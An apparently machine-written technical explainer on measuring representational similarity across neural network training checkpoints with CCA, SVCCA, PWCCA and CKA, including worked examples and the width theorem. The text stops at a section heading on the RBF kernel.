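# Comparing neural network representations across training checkpoints with CCA and CKA

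## What is compared when two checkpoints are compared

Researchers compare representations across training checkpoints to study how a neural network develops as it learns. A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and outputs a single number, its activation. Training changes the weights in many small steps. During training, researchers save copies of all the weights, called checkpoints.

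A network's accuracy at a checkpoint shows how well it does its task, but very little about what is happening in the layers between input and output. Since 2017, researchers have studied those layers by scoring, usually from 0 to 1, how similar a layer's activations at one checkpoint are to those at another. Most of these scores are based on either canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA). CCA finds directions in two sets of activations that correlate as strongly as possible, and SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA are refinements of it. CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities between inputs in one set of activations matches the pattern in the other. The best-known claim from this work is that layers near the input reach their final form before layers near the output, which is called bottom-up convergence.

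### The activation matrix

In *SVCCA*, the paper that brought canonical correlation to this problem, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) describe a neuron by its responses to a finite set of real inputs, and later work has followed them. A complete description would list the neuron's output for every possible input, but they point out that nobody could store or interpret such a list, and that behaviour on random inputs is of little interest.

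The researcher picks n inputs, runs them through one checkpoint, and records the activation of each of the p neurons in a layer. The layer's representation is the resulting matrix X, with n rows and p columns. Running the same inputs through another checkpoint gives a second matrix, Y. Following *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), the researcher then centers each column by subtracting its mean, which removes a neuron's constant background level and leaves only its variation across inputs. A similarity measure is a function s(X, Y) that turns the two matrices into one number.

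Each column of the matrix represents one neuron as a vector with n coordinates, one per input. Raghu and colleagues identify a layer with the subspace that these vectors span, and CCA grew out of this view. Each row represents one input as a point in a p-dimensional activation space, so the layer can also be seen as a cloud of n points, some close together and some far apart. CKA grew out of this second view. The term "activation vector" can refer to either a column or a row. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) uses it for the column and notes in a footnote that other authors use it for the row.

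Both checkpoints must receive the same inputs in the same order, so that each row of X corresponds to the same row of Y. The inputs usually come from the training set or from held-out data, and the choice can change the result. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One group learned the true labels, and another learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. The output layers agreed closely within both groups on training images, but only within the true-label group on test images. A similarity score therefore depends on the inputs as well as the layer, and a study that uses only training images may count memorized answers as agreement. For networks that read text, each row is normally one token (a word or piece of a word) at its position in the text, so a few documents supply thousands of rows.

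Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, need one more decision. Such a layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so each of its channels yields a whole grid of activations per input where an ordinary neuron yields one number. One option is to treat the grid positions (the "pixels" of the layer) as extra examples, which makes the matrix very tall. The other is to treat them as extra neurons, which makes it very wide. In the image networks that Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared, the first layer has 96 channels on a 55 × 55 grid. A thousand images then give either 3,025,000 rows and 96 columns, or 1,000 rows and 290,400 columns. (The three million rows are far from independent, since neighbouring patches of one photograph look alike.)

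Raghu and colleagues recommend treating positions as extra examples when the two matrices come from the same layer at different times, because each position then corresponds to the same patch of the image in both. The patches do not match between two different layers, so there they recommend treating positions as extra neurons. In their image experiments, Morcos and colleagues instead average each channel over all positions. This gives 1,000 rows and 96 columns in the example above but loses where in the image a feature appeared. Two published scores for "the same layer" can therefore come from matrices of quite different shapes.

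### Why subtraction is not enough

A layer with two neurons can show the problem with comparing X and Y by the size of their difference. Suppose three images produce the centered activations in the second column of the table below, and one neuron in the next layer combines them with weights 1 and 2.

| | Original | Neurons swapped | Rotated by 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) |
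| Image 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Image 3 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Weights in the next layer | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| Result for images 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |

The next layer receives exactly the same sums in all three cases. Yet the squared differences between the original matrix and the swapped one add up to 16, while the squared entries of the original add up to 8. Two matrices of this size with nothing in common (an inner product of zero) would also differ by 16. For the rotated matrix, the squared differences from the original add up to about 4.7. Pairing off neurons one by one would not recover the match here either, because each rotated neuron is a blend of the two old ones.

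Kornblith and colleagues state the general rule, of which swaps and rotations are special cases. If the next layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, biases β and a nonlinear function σ, then for any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel.

Swapping neurons is a symmetry of the whole network, because renumbering a layer's neurons and moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them gives an equivalent network. With a rotation, the next layer can compensate by adjusting its weights, but the layer that produces the activations may be unable to output the rotated ones. For example, many networks use a nonlinearity that never outputs negative numbers, and rotating its outputs will often make some of them negative.

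Differences in how features are assigned to neurons may matter less within a single training run. Two networks that started from different random weights have no reason to put the same feature in the same neuron, but two checkpoints of one run do, because neuron 17 at step 10,000 is a slightly altered version of neuron 17 at step 9,000. The results from Morcos and colleagues fit this. When they compared separate networks, CCA revealed the difference between networks trained on true and shuffled labels, while plain Euclidean and cosine distances did not. When they followed LSTMs (recurrent networks that read text one token at a time) through training, the plain distances did show lower layers settling first, though less clearly than CCA. Their clearest example of the plain distances failing is a toy recurrent network whose internal state rotates at every step. CCA scores all the states as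 equivalent, and the plain distances mostly do not. But those states are steps along a sequence with the weights held fixed, so the example doesn't show how much a real layer rotates during training.

### Three invariances

An invariance is a change to the activations that does not alter the score. Three invariances distinguish the common measures. Each change can be applied to X, to Y, or to both independently.

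| Invariance | Change that leaves the score unaltered | What the score can no longer register | What it still depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invertible linear | X becomes XA, for any invertible A | Distances and angles between inputs; how strongly each direction varies | The subspace that the neurons span |
| Orthogonal | X becomes XU, where UᵀU = I (rotations, reflections, swaps) | Which neuron carries which signal | All distances and angles between inputs |
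| Isotropic scaling | X becomes αX, for any α > 0 | The overall size of the activations | Angles, and the ratios between distances |

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that every swap of neurons is an orthogonal transformation, and that every orthogonal transformation and every isotropic rescaling is an invertible linear transformation. CCA is invariant to all of these changes, while linear CKA is invariant only to orthogonal transformations and isotropic rescaling.

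Researchers disagree about which invariance is right for neural networks. Raghu and colleagues favour the broadest, invariance to any invertible linear transformation, because a following linear layer could undo such a transformation. Kornblith and colleagues reply that this discards too much information. For example, in the two-neuron layer, multiplying the second neuron by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the output unchanged. But images 2 and 3, which were the closest pair at a distance of 2, are now the farthest apart, at 200. A score with invertible linear invariance still gives the original and rescaled layers the maximum similarity.

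Kornblith and colleagues have empirical reasons for thinking that such stretching matters. Networks from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most across inputs), so training reproduces the relative strength of directions. Gradient descent is also sensitive to relative strength, because even a linear model learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. They also object on mathematical grounds to scores that are invariant to invertible linear transformations. Once a layer has as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs, its columns span the whole space of possible activations on those inputs, and these scores cannot tell such layers apart. The wide matrix above has 290,400 columns for 1,000 images, far more than are needed for this problem to arise.

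A similarity measure cannot be invariant to both rotations and separate rescaling of each neuron without being invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because those two together generate all of them. One has to choose, and in a study of training the choice determines which question is being asked. Suppose that between two checkpoints a faint direction in a layer grows until it dominates, while the span of the neurons stays the same. CCA shows no change, because the next layer could have read that direction all along, but CKA shows a considerable change, because the inputs now lie in a different arrangement. If every activation in the layer doubles, neither measure changes, though a plot of activation sizes would show the doubling.

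### Where the measures come from

These ideas are older than deep learning. Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, introduced canonical correlations for problems such as comparing the wind at two places, or people's mental test scores with their physical measurements. He looked for relations that are unchanged by any linear remixing of the variables within each set. The row reading comes from psychology. Shepard and Chipman compared two sets of similarity relations among the same objects in 1970, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, applied the idea to neuroscience, where no one knows which unit of a model should correspond to which recorded cell or patch of brain. They therefore described each system by a table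 of distances between its responses to the same stimuli, and compared the tables. In machine learning, Li and colleagues (2015) tried the most literal approach, training four image classifiers from different random starts and pairing the neurons of two of them by correlation. In the first layer, the best-matched pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. The networks seemed to share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them, which was a good reason to use a method that compares subspaces.

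### Three ways to line up the checkpoints

A measure gives one number for each pair of matrices, and a training run provides many possible pairs. The most common design fixes a layer and compares each checkpoint with the last one. The resulting similarity-to-final curve shows when the layer comes to resemble its final state, and the claim of bottom-up convergence rests mostly on curves of this kind. The curve always ends at 1 because the last point compares a matrix with itself, so only the path to that point is informative. The reference point is also somewhat arbitrary, since training for longer would have produced a different final checkpoint. Where the curve is flat, the layer may not be changing, or it may be changing while remaining equally similar to its final state.

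Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one resolves that ambiguity, because it measures how fast the layer is changing now, but it hides slow drift. If a single neuron's response vector turns by 5 degrees between checkpoints, always in the same plane, it correlates at 0.996 with its previous self every time, yet after 18 checkpoints its correlation with its starting point is zero. The scores also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, so a researcher who saves often early in training and rarely later will see change appear to speed up because of the schedule alone. Comparing every checkpoint of a layer with every other combines both designs. When the scores are plotted as a grid, the last column is the similarity-to-final curve, and the cells next to the diagonal show the step-by-step changes.

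The remaining design also compares different layers with each other. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at many moments of training with every layer of the finished network, and drew each moment as a heatmap with layers along both axes. This was practical because SVCCA takes little compute next to methods that train an auxiliary network for every comparison. The diagonal of each heatmap repeats the similarity-to-final scores. The cells off the diagonal show whether a half-trained layer resembles its own final state in particular or would match several other layers of the finished network just as well, which a curve for one layer cannot show. They also show patterns that come from the network's architecture. In the convolutional network that Raghu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, each batch-normalization layer, which only rescales and shifts its input, scored almost 1 against the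 layer before it. In their residual network, where skip connections copy earlier activations forward, the heatmap had stripes.

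## Canonical correlation, SVCCA and projection weighting

CCA compares two layers through weighted sums of their neurons. For the centered matrices X and Y from two checkpoints, the weighted sums Xw and Ys are each a list of n numbers, one per input. CCA finds the weights w and s that make the two lists correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums that correlate as strongly as possible while being uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The output is a list of correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) are two proposed ways to turn this list into one score while keeping unimportant directions from determining the result.

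### From covariances to correlations

The derivation that Morcos and colleagues give starts from three tables of covariances. XᵀX holds the covariances among X's neurons, YᵀY those among Y's neurons, and XᵀY those between a neuron of X and a neuron of Y. (A covariance also needs dividing by n − 1, but that factor cancels.) The quantity to maximize is

corr(Xw, Ys) = wᵀXᵀYs / ( √(wᵀXᵀXw) · √(sᵀYᵀYs) )

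The denominator is awkward, because it depends on how strongly each neuron varies and on how much the neurons within a layer overlap. Whitening removes both complications. It remixes and rescales the neurons of each layer so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. In symbols, u = (XᵀX)¹ᐟ²w replaces w and v = (YᵀY)¹ᐟ²s replaces s, which gives

corr(Xw, Ys) = uᵀMv / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖), where M = (XᵀX)⁻¹ᐟ² XᵀY (YᵀY)⁻¹ᐟ²

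The singular value decomposition of the whitened cross-covariance M solves the problem. It factors M into UΛVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal of Λ holds the non-negative singular values in descending order. The largest singular value is the first canonical correlation ρ₁, and the first columns of U and V are the u and v that achieve it. The second singular value is ρ₂, and so on, up to the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Undoing the whitening turns each uᵢ back into weights wᵢ, and the weighted sum hᵢ = Xwᵢ is called a canonical variable. The canonical variables of one layer are uncorrelated with each other.

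A small case with four images and two neurons per checkpoint can be worked by hand.

| | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | 1 | 25 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Image 2 | 1 | −25 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| Image 3 | −1 | 25 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Image 4 | −1 | −25 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Within each checkpoint the two neurons happen to be uncorrelated, so XᵀX and YᵀY are diagonal, with entries 4 and 2,500 for XᵀX and 8 and 8 for YᵀY. The rows of XᵀY are (4, 4) and (60, −60). Whitening divides each entry of XᵀY by the square roots of the matching diagonal entries of XᵀX and YᵀY, so the rows of M are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.42, −0.42). The singular values of M are 1 and 0.6.

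No neuron in X has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in Y, but the first canonical correlation is 1. It pairs X's first neuron with the sum of Y's two neurons, (2, 2, −2, −2). The second canonical correlation is 0.6 and pairs X's second neuron with the difference between Y's neurons. X's second neuron varies 25 times as strongly as its first, but this does not affect either canonical correlation.

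Kornblith and colleagues use an equivalent formulation that makes the geometry clearer. If the columns of P are an orthonormal basis for the space that X's neurons span, and the columns of Q are one for Y's, then the canonical correlations are the singular values of PᵀQ, which are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A correlation of 1 corresponds to a direction the subspaces share, and a correlation of 0 corresponds to a direction in one that is perpendicular to everything in the other.

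Two common summaries of p correlations are the mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, and the mean squared correlation, (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p. In the example, these are 0.8 and 0.68. The mean squared correlation is the fraction of the variance in the whitened X that a linear regression on Y can explain. Squaring shrinks weak correlations more than strong ones, so a long tail of correlations around 0.2 adds much less to the score. Raghu and colleagues used the unsquared mean.

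### SVCCA and the 99% cut-off

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including directions in which a layer hardly varies. If a direction contains only rounding error, whitening scales it up to the size of the layer's main signal, and CCA then searches for a match in the other checkpoint. Kornblith and colleagues note that small perturbations can change CCA's output a lot when a matrix has some directions much weaker than others.

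SVCCA removes low-variance directions before running CCA. Raghu and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to X and Y separately, keep the fewest directions that account for 99% of the variance in each, run CCA on those directions, and average the correlations.

Raghu et al. (2017) found evidence that a layer's task depends on few of its directions. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and used SVCCA to find the directions that the two versions of a layer shared most closely. They then projected the layer's output onto the top few of these directions, without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching that accuracy took far more dimensions when they instead kept randomly chosen neurons or the neurons with the highest activations. The useful directions were spread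 over many neurons, since even 100 well-chosen neurons could not preserve the accuracy that 20 directions gave.

Raghu and colleagues illustrate the need for truncation with three subspaces. A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 coincide with A. The other 150 are noise in B but carry other useful information in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. Truncation reduces B to about 50 dimensions and leaves C at 200, so the number of directions kept distinguishes the two cases. But the final SVCCA score is 1 in both, because SVCCA averages the correlations over the size of the smaller subspace, which is 50 each time.

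The argument works better for two checkpoints of one layer, where the widths are equal. Suppose a layer of 200 neurons has 50 strong directions that do not change between two checkpoints and 150 weak ones that change completely. With plenty of inputs, the plain mean is near 50/200, or 0.25. After truncation, only the 50 strong directions remain, and the score is close to 1. If the 150 changing directions are also strong, truncation keeps them and the score stays near 0.25.

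How many directions survive depends on how one reads the 99% rule. The main text of the paper speaks of 99% of the variance. The variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, so this rule sums squares. The formula in the appendix instead keeps the smallest number of directions whose singular values, unsquared, add up to 99% of the total. The difference can be large. Take 100 directions whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100:

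| Rule | Total over 100 directions | Directions needed for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of squared singular values (variance) | 1.635 | 38 |
| Sum of singular values (appendix) | 5.187 | 95 |

The appendix rule never keeps fewer directions than the variance rule, and on a spectrum like this one it keeps nearly all of them. Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al. both describe SVCCA with the variance rule. Two studies that report "SVCCA at 99%" may therefore have averaged over quite different numbers of directions.

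The choice of rule changes the score even in the four-image example, where X's singular values are 50 and 2. By variance, the strong neuron accounts for 99.8%, so SVCCA drops the weak one, even though it matched perfectly, and the only remaining correlation is 0.6. By the appendix rule, the strong neuron accounts for 96.2%, so SVCCA keeps both and the score is 0.8. Truncation is based on the assumption that low-variance directions are unimportant, but SVCCA doesn't check whether this is true for a given layer.

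SVCCA also loses some of CCA's invariance. An invertible linear map can turn a strong direction into a weak one and so change which directions pass the cut-off. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list SVCCA as invariant to such maps only if the retained subspace stays the same. In the heatmaps of Raghu and colleagues, batch-normalization layers score slightly below 1 against the layer before them because the rescaling changes which directions make up the 99%. Plain CCA would give exactly 1. Similarly, if a direction slowly strengthens during training, it enters the comparison at the checkpoint where it crosses the cut-off, and the SVCCA score can jump there even though the layer changed smoothly.

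Ridge CCA is a softer alternative that adds a constant κ to each direction's variance before whitening. This has little effect on high-variance directions and reduces the weight of low-variance ones without removing them. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalization, ridge CCA gives the mean squared CCA correlation when κ is zero and linear CKA as κ goes to infinity. They advise against it for exploratory work because the researcher has to choose κ, and choosing it by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

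### Directions that settle and directions that drift

Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks on two text datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. At many points in training, they ran CCA between a layer's current activations and its activations at the final step T, and sorted all the correlations. In all three settings, performance reached about its final level well before T, but many of the correlations were still far from their final values at that point and kept changing for the rest of training.

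This is a problem for a similarity-to-final curve based on the plain mean. The curve keeps climbing as long as any directions are still moving, so it can suggest that a layer is developing when the part the task depends on has already settled. (The code released with the two papers, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), outputs the full list of correlations along with the directions, so a researcher can plot the list before averaging it.)

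In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the directions that settle early stay settled. They ran CCA between a layer at an early step and the same layer halfway through training. They took the 100 directions with the highest correlations as the stable group and the 100 with the lowest as the unstable group, then measured how similar each group was to the layer at all the other steps. The stable group remained highly similar throughout, while the unstable group quickly became uncorrelated with the layer.

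Some of this gap arises because the two groups were selected to differ at T/2. Morcos and colleagues attribute a sudden spike in the unstable curve at that step to the same cause. The behaviour far from T/2 is more informative because the groups were not selected to differ there. The stable group was still present at the end of training, half a run later, which would be surprising if its high correlations at T/2 were due to chance.

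Morcos and colleagues call the stable directions signal and the unstable ones noise. The noise label is harder to accept. If accuracy holds steady while a direction changes, the network doesn't need that direction's final form, but it could still be using the direction at each moment, for instance if training keeps replacing one adequate feature with another. To show that the unstable directions are noise, one would have to delete them and check whether accuracy holds. The projection experiment of Raghu and colleagues comes close, but they selected directions by comparing separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that a network can do without the directions that drift during a run.

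### Projection weighting

If some canonical correlations matter more than others, it makes sense to weight them. Morcos and colleagues first considered averaging only the significant correlations, using Bartlett's statistical test to estimate how many there are. They decided against the test because it is iterative and computationally intensive. PWCCA requires less computation and weights each canonical variable by how much of the layer's original activations it accounts for.

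The calculation starts from the canonical variables h₁, h₂, … of the first layer, scaled to unit length. Since numerical errors can leave them slightly correlated, Morcos and colleagues orthonormalize them again. They then take the inner product of each hᵢ with the activation vector xⱼ of every neuron in the layer, and add up the absolute values:

α̃ᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, x₂⟩| + … + |⟨hᵢ, xₚ⟩|

Dividing each α̃ᵢ by the total of all the α̃ᵢ gives weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The PWCCA similarity is the weighted average α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … .

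Suppose a comparison of two checkpoints gives ten correlations, three of 0.95 and seven of 0.2. The plain mean is 0.425, which makes the layer look less than halfway to its final state. If the directions with the three strong correlations carry 90% of the weight, PWCCA gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If they carry only 10%, it gives 0.275. PWCCA therefore raises the score above the plain mean only when the matched directions are the prominent ones, which Morcos and colleagues expect to be the usual case in trained networks.

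The weights come entirely from the first matrix, so swapping the matrices can change the score. In the four-image example, X's two directions have raw weights of 2 and 50. With X first, the perfect match gets only 3.8% of the weight, and PWCCA is 0.62. With Y first, the two directions have equal weight, and PWCCA is 0.80. Morcos and colleagues note in a footnote that the measure is therefore not a true distance. When Kornblith and colleagues tested it, they added the scores from both orders.

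In a checkpoint study, what PWCCA measures depends on which checkpoint supplies the weights. If the final checkpoint supplies them, the score measures how much of the final representation is already present. If the earlier checkpoint does, it measures how much of the current representation will survive to the end of training. A direction that starts weak and becomes dominant gets a large weight in the first score and very little in the second. Both scores are reasonable to plot, but they give different curves, so a paper that reports PWCCA over training should state which checkpoint supplied the weights.

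The absolute values also make PWCCA give low-variance directions more weight than a variance weighting would. A direction with a tenth of the amplitude of another, spread over the neurons in the same way, gets a tenth of the weight, though it has only a hundredth of the variance. The appendix rule for SVCCA also favors low-variance directions in this way, for the same reason. Kornblith and colleagues show that replacing the absolute values with squares, and squaring the correlations too, turns PWCCA into the fraction of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. This fraction is 0.36 for the four-image example.

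Because the weights use absolute values, they also depend on how a direction is spread across neurons. Four neurons that share a direction equally give it twice the raw weight that a single neuron would, at the same total variance. Rotating the first layer's activations can therefore change the score, and Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as not invariant to rotations or invertible linear maps. The score is still invariant to invertible linear maps of the second layer, because the calculation uses only that layer's span.

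Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial layers, where the right answer is known, using 200 neurons and 2,000 datapoints. In the first layer, k neurons carried random signals and the other 200 − k carried noise of smaller magnitude, with k varied from 20 to 199. The second layer contained the same signals after a random rotation, plus fresh noise. Because the two layers share all of the signal, a good measure should give high similarity for every value of k.

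The plain mean failed this test badly. With 20 signal neurons out of 200, it would be only about 0.1 if the noise directions were uncorrelated. PWCCA stayed largely steady as the share of signal fell, and SVCCA did better than the plain mean but worse than PWCCA. This result depends on the noise being weaker than the signal, because both methods use that difference to tell them apart. Morcos and colleagues defend this choice by citing work on compressing networks, where removing small weights does little harm. But if a network stored something important in a weak direction, PWCCA would discount it along with the noise.

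Real networks have no known answer to check the methods against. When Morcos and colleagues compared separately trained image networks, all three methods showed the same broad pattern, but the plain mean did not show that networks trained on true labels become more alike again in the last two layers. They also report that the plain mean and SVCCA overestimate the distance between early layers, but this is relative to PWCCA, so it doesn't establish which method is right. In their deeper LSTM, replacing the weighted mean with the plain one also noticeably changed the layers' convergence curves during training.

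### The width theorem

Weighting and truncation are both attempts to fix the summary. Kornblith and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection about very wide layers. The problem comes from invariance to invertible linear maps, and they prove that it affects every measure with this invariance.

Their theorem concerns two n × p matrices X and Y, both of rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. If a measure s is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. To prove this, we use the fact that the n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add p − n rows to form an invertible square matrix X′. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and the first n rows of X′A = Y′ give XA = Y. Since an invertible linear map takes X to Y, s must have the same value for both.

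In a checkpoint study, let X be a layer at some step, and let Y and Z both be the same layer at the end of training. By the theorem, the layer's similarity to its final state equals the final state's similarity to itself, which is the maximum. This holds at every checkpoint where X has full rank, including random initialization, so the similarity-to-final curve is flat at 1. PWCCA also gives 1 at each of these checkpoints, because any weighted average of correlations that all equal 1 is 1.

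Some canonical correlations must equal 1 even before the layers are that wide. Centering removes one dimension, so the columns of both matrices lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, where two subspaces must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than n − 1. If X has rank r₁ and Y has rank r₂, at least r₁ + r₂ − (n − 1) of the canonical correlations equal 1, whatever the layers have learned. In the four-image example, the first correlation had to be perfect because two planes in a three-dimensional space always share a line, so it gives no information about the two checkpoints. With 512 neurons at each checkpoint and 800 images, at least 225 of the 512 correlations equal 1, so the mean is at least about 0.44.

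The online chapter *Canonical Correlation Analysis* gives a corresponding rule for estimation, in which the sum of the two ranks determines the minimum number of samples. For two checkpoints of one layer, this means more than twice as many examples as neurons, which is stricter than the theorem's condition. Meeting this requirement rules out only the guaranteed matches, and chance can still inflate the correlations when examples are scarce or nearly duplicate each other.

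Many checkpoint studies meet this requirement. A fully connected layer of 512 neurons needs 1,025 images, and CIFAR-10's test set alone has 10,000. The image networks of Morcos and colleagues have at most 512 columns per layer at their default size when each channel is averaged over positions, so 1,025 images are enough for them too. Language model studies also usually have enough data. Kornblith and colleagues got 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences when they compared Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and all the CCA-based measures matched layers reasonably well in that comparison.

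The choice of matrix shape is decisive for convolutional layers. If positions in the layer of 96 channels on a 55 × 55 grid count as extra neurons, the matrix has 290,400 columns but only 1,000 rows, one per image, and plain CCA returns 1 for any two full-rank checkpoints. Counting positions as extra examples avoids this problem. Adding images may not help, because a layer with 96 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 98,304 neurons and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a similarity measure to need more examples than the network was trained on.

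SVCCA can avoid guaranteed matches only if it discards enough directions. For example, if there are 1,000 images and the 99% rule keeps 600 directions at each checkpoint, at least 201 of the 600 correlations still equal 1. The appendix version of the rule keeps more directions than the variance version, so it makes guaranteed matches more likely.

To save computation with the flattened matrices, Raghu and colleagues also propose applying a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its grid of activations as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of its images, and the layers treat the image edges as wrapping around, then activations at different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix splits into one block per frequency, each only as wide as the number of channels. For the 55 × 55 layer, this replaces one table of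 84 billion entries with 3,025 blocks of 96 × 96, or about 28 million entries. It also eases the width problem, since each comparison is between two sets of 96 columns, for which 1,000 images are plenty. Real datasets satisfy the assumption about shifted copies only roughly, but Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of a residual network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found the covariances between frequencies close to zero even without adding the shifted images.

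The width problem is especially serious for claims about which layers settle first. In a typical convolutional network, the grids shrink with depth, so layers near the input often have the most neurons when each position in each channel counts as a separate neuron. With too few images, those layers would score 1 against their final state from the first checkpoint onward, while narrower layers near the output would start lower and climb. The plot would look like bottom-up convergence even if every layer learned at the same rate. The same-layer comparisons that Raghu and colleagues recommend avoid this by counting positions as examples, so it is worth checking the shape of the matrix before interpreting the order of the layers in any CCA curve from a convolutional network.

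## Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) builds a table for each checkpoint of how similar every pair of inputs is, then scores how well the two tables agree. It does this without pairing up directions in the two representations. Stretching a single direction changes the score, so the width theorem does not apply to CKA.

### From Gram matrices to a score

The table is the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, whose entry for images i and j is the dot product of rows i and j of X. The entry is large and positive when the two images drive the same neurons the same way, and negative when they drive them in opposite ways. The left half of this table comes from the two-neuron layer in the first section, and the right half comes from the same layer after its second neuron's activations have grown by a factor of 100.

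| | Original: image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Stretched: image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Image 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 10,001 | −9,999 |
| Image 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −9,999 | 10,001 |

The swapped and rotated versions of that layer have the same Gram matrix as the original. If U is a rotation, then (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so rotations don't change any score that uses only the Gram matrix.

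Every row of both tables adds up to zero because the neurons were centered first. For a Gram matrix computed from uncentered activations, multiplying on both sides by H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of n ones, has the same effect. This subtracts the row and column means. Without centering, a large constant offset in the activations can dominate the score. Suppose one neuron outputs 101, 99, 101, 99 for four images and another outputs 101, 101, 99, 99. Their variations are uncorrelated, but the similarity score between their uncentered Gram matrices is 0.9998. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, trace the uncentered score to Cristianini and colleagues in 2001 and credit Cortes and colleagues (2012) with showing the importance of centering in practice.

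The next ingredient is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With K from one checkpoint and L from the other, its usual estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace multiplies each centered entry of K by the matching entry of L and adds up the products. For the two tables above, the sum is 40,036, and dividing by (3 − 1)² gives 10,009.

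That number means little by itself, because it depends on the size of the activations. If every activation in X doubles, every entry of K quadruples and so does HSIC. A curve of raw HSIC over training could therefore rise only because a layer's outputs were growing. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by what each representation scores against itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

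CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, each treated as a vector of n² numbers. For the original and stretched layers, CKA is 40,036 / (6.32 × 20,000), or about 0.32, while CCA is 1.

Measuring the distance between the two Gram matrices, instead of the angle, keeps the information about their size. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies this alternative, partly because the squared distance has an unbiased estimator and CKA has none. In a checkpoint study, the distance would detect a uniform doubling of the activations, which CKA cannot.

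### The same score from neurons

With dot products as the measure of similarity, CKA can also be computed from pairs of neurons. The step rests on an identity that Kornblith and colleagues put at the centre of their paper:

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

Here ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The left side compares examples with examples. The right side takes the dot product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y, squares it and adds up the results. For centered activations, linear CKA is therefore

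CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

In the stretched layer, the first neuron has a dot product of 6 with its original activations, the second has 200, and the cross terms are zero. The numerator is 36 + 40,000 = 40,036, as before.

The choice between the two forms depends on which takes less computation. For 75,804 tokens, a Gram matrix has 5.7 billion entries, while the table of dot products between two layers of 512 neurons has about 262,000. For 1,000 images and the flattened convolutional layer with 290,400 columns, the Gram matrix is much smaller, with a million entries. Neither form needs the matrix decompositions that CCA requires. Statisticians already had the formula for linear CKA, which equals the RV coefficient of Robert and Escoufier (1976) and Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951).

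### The RBF kernel

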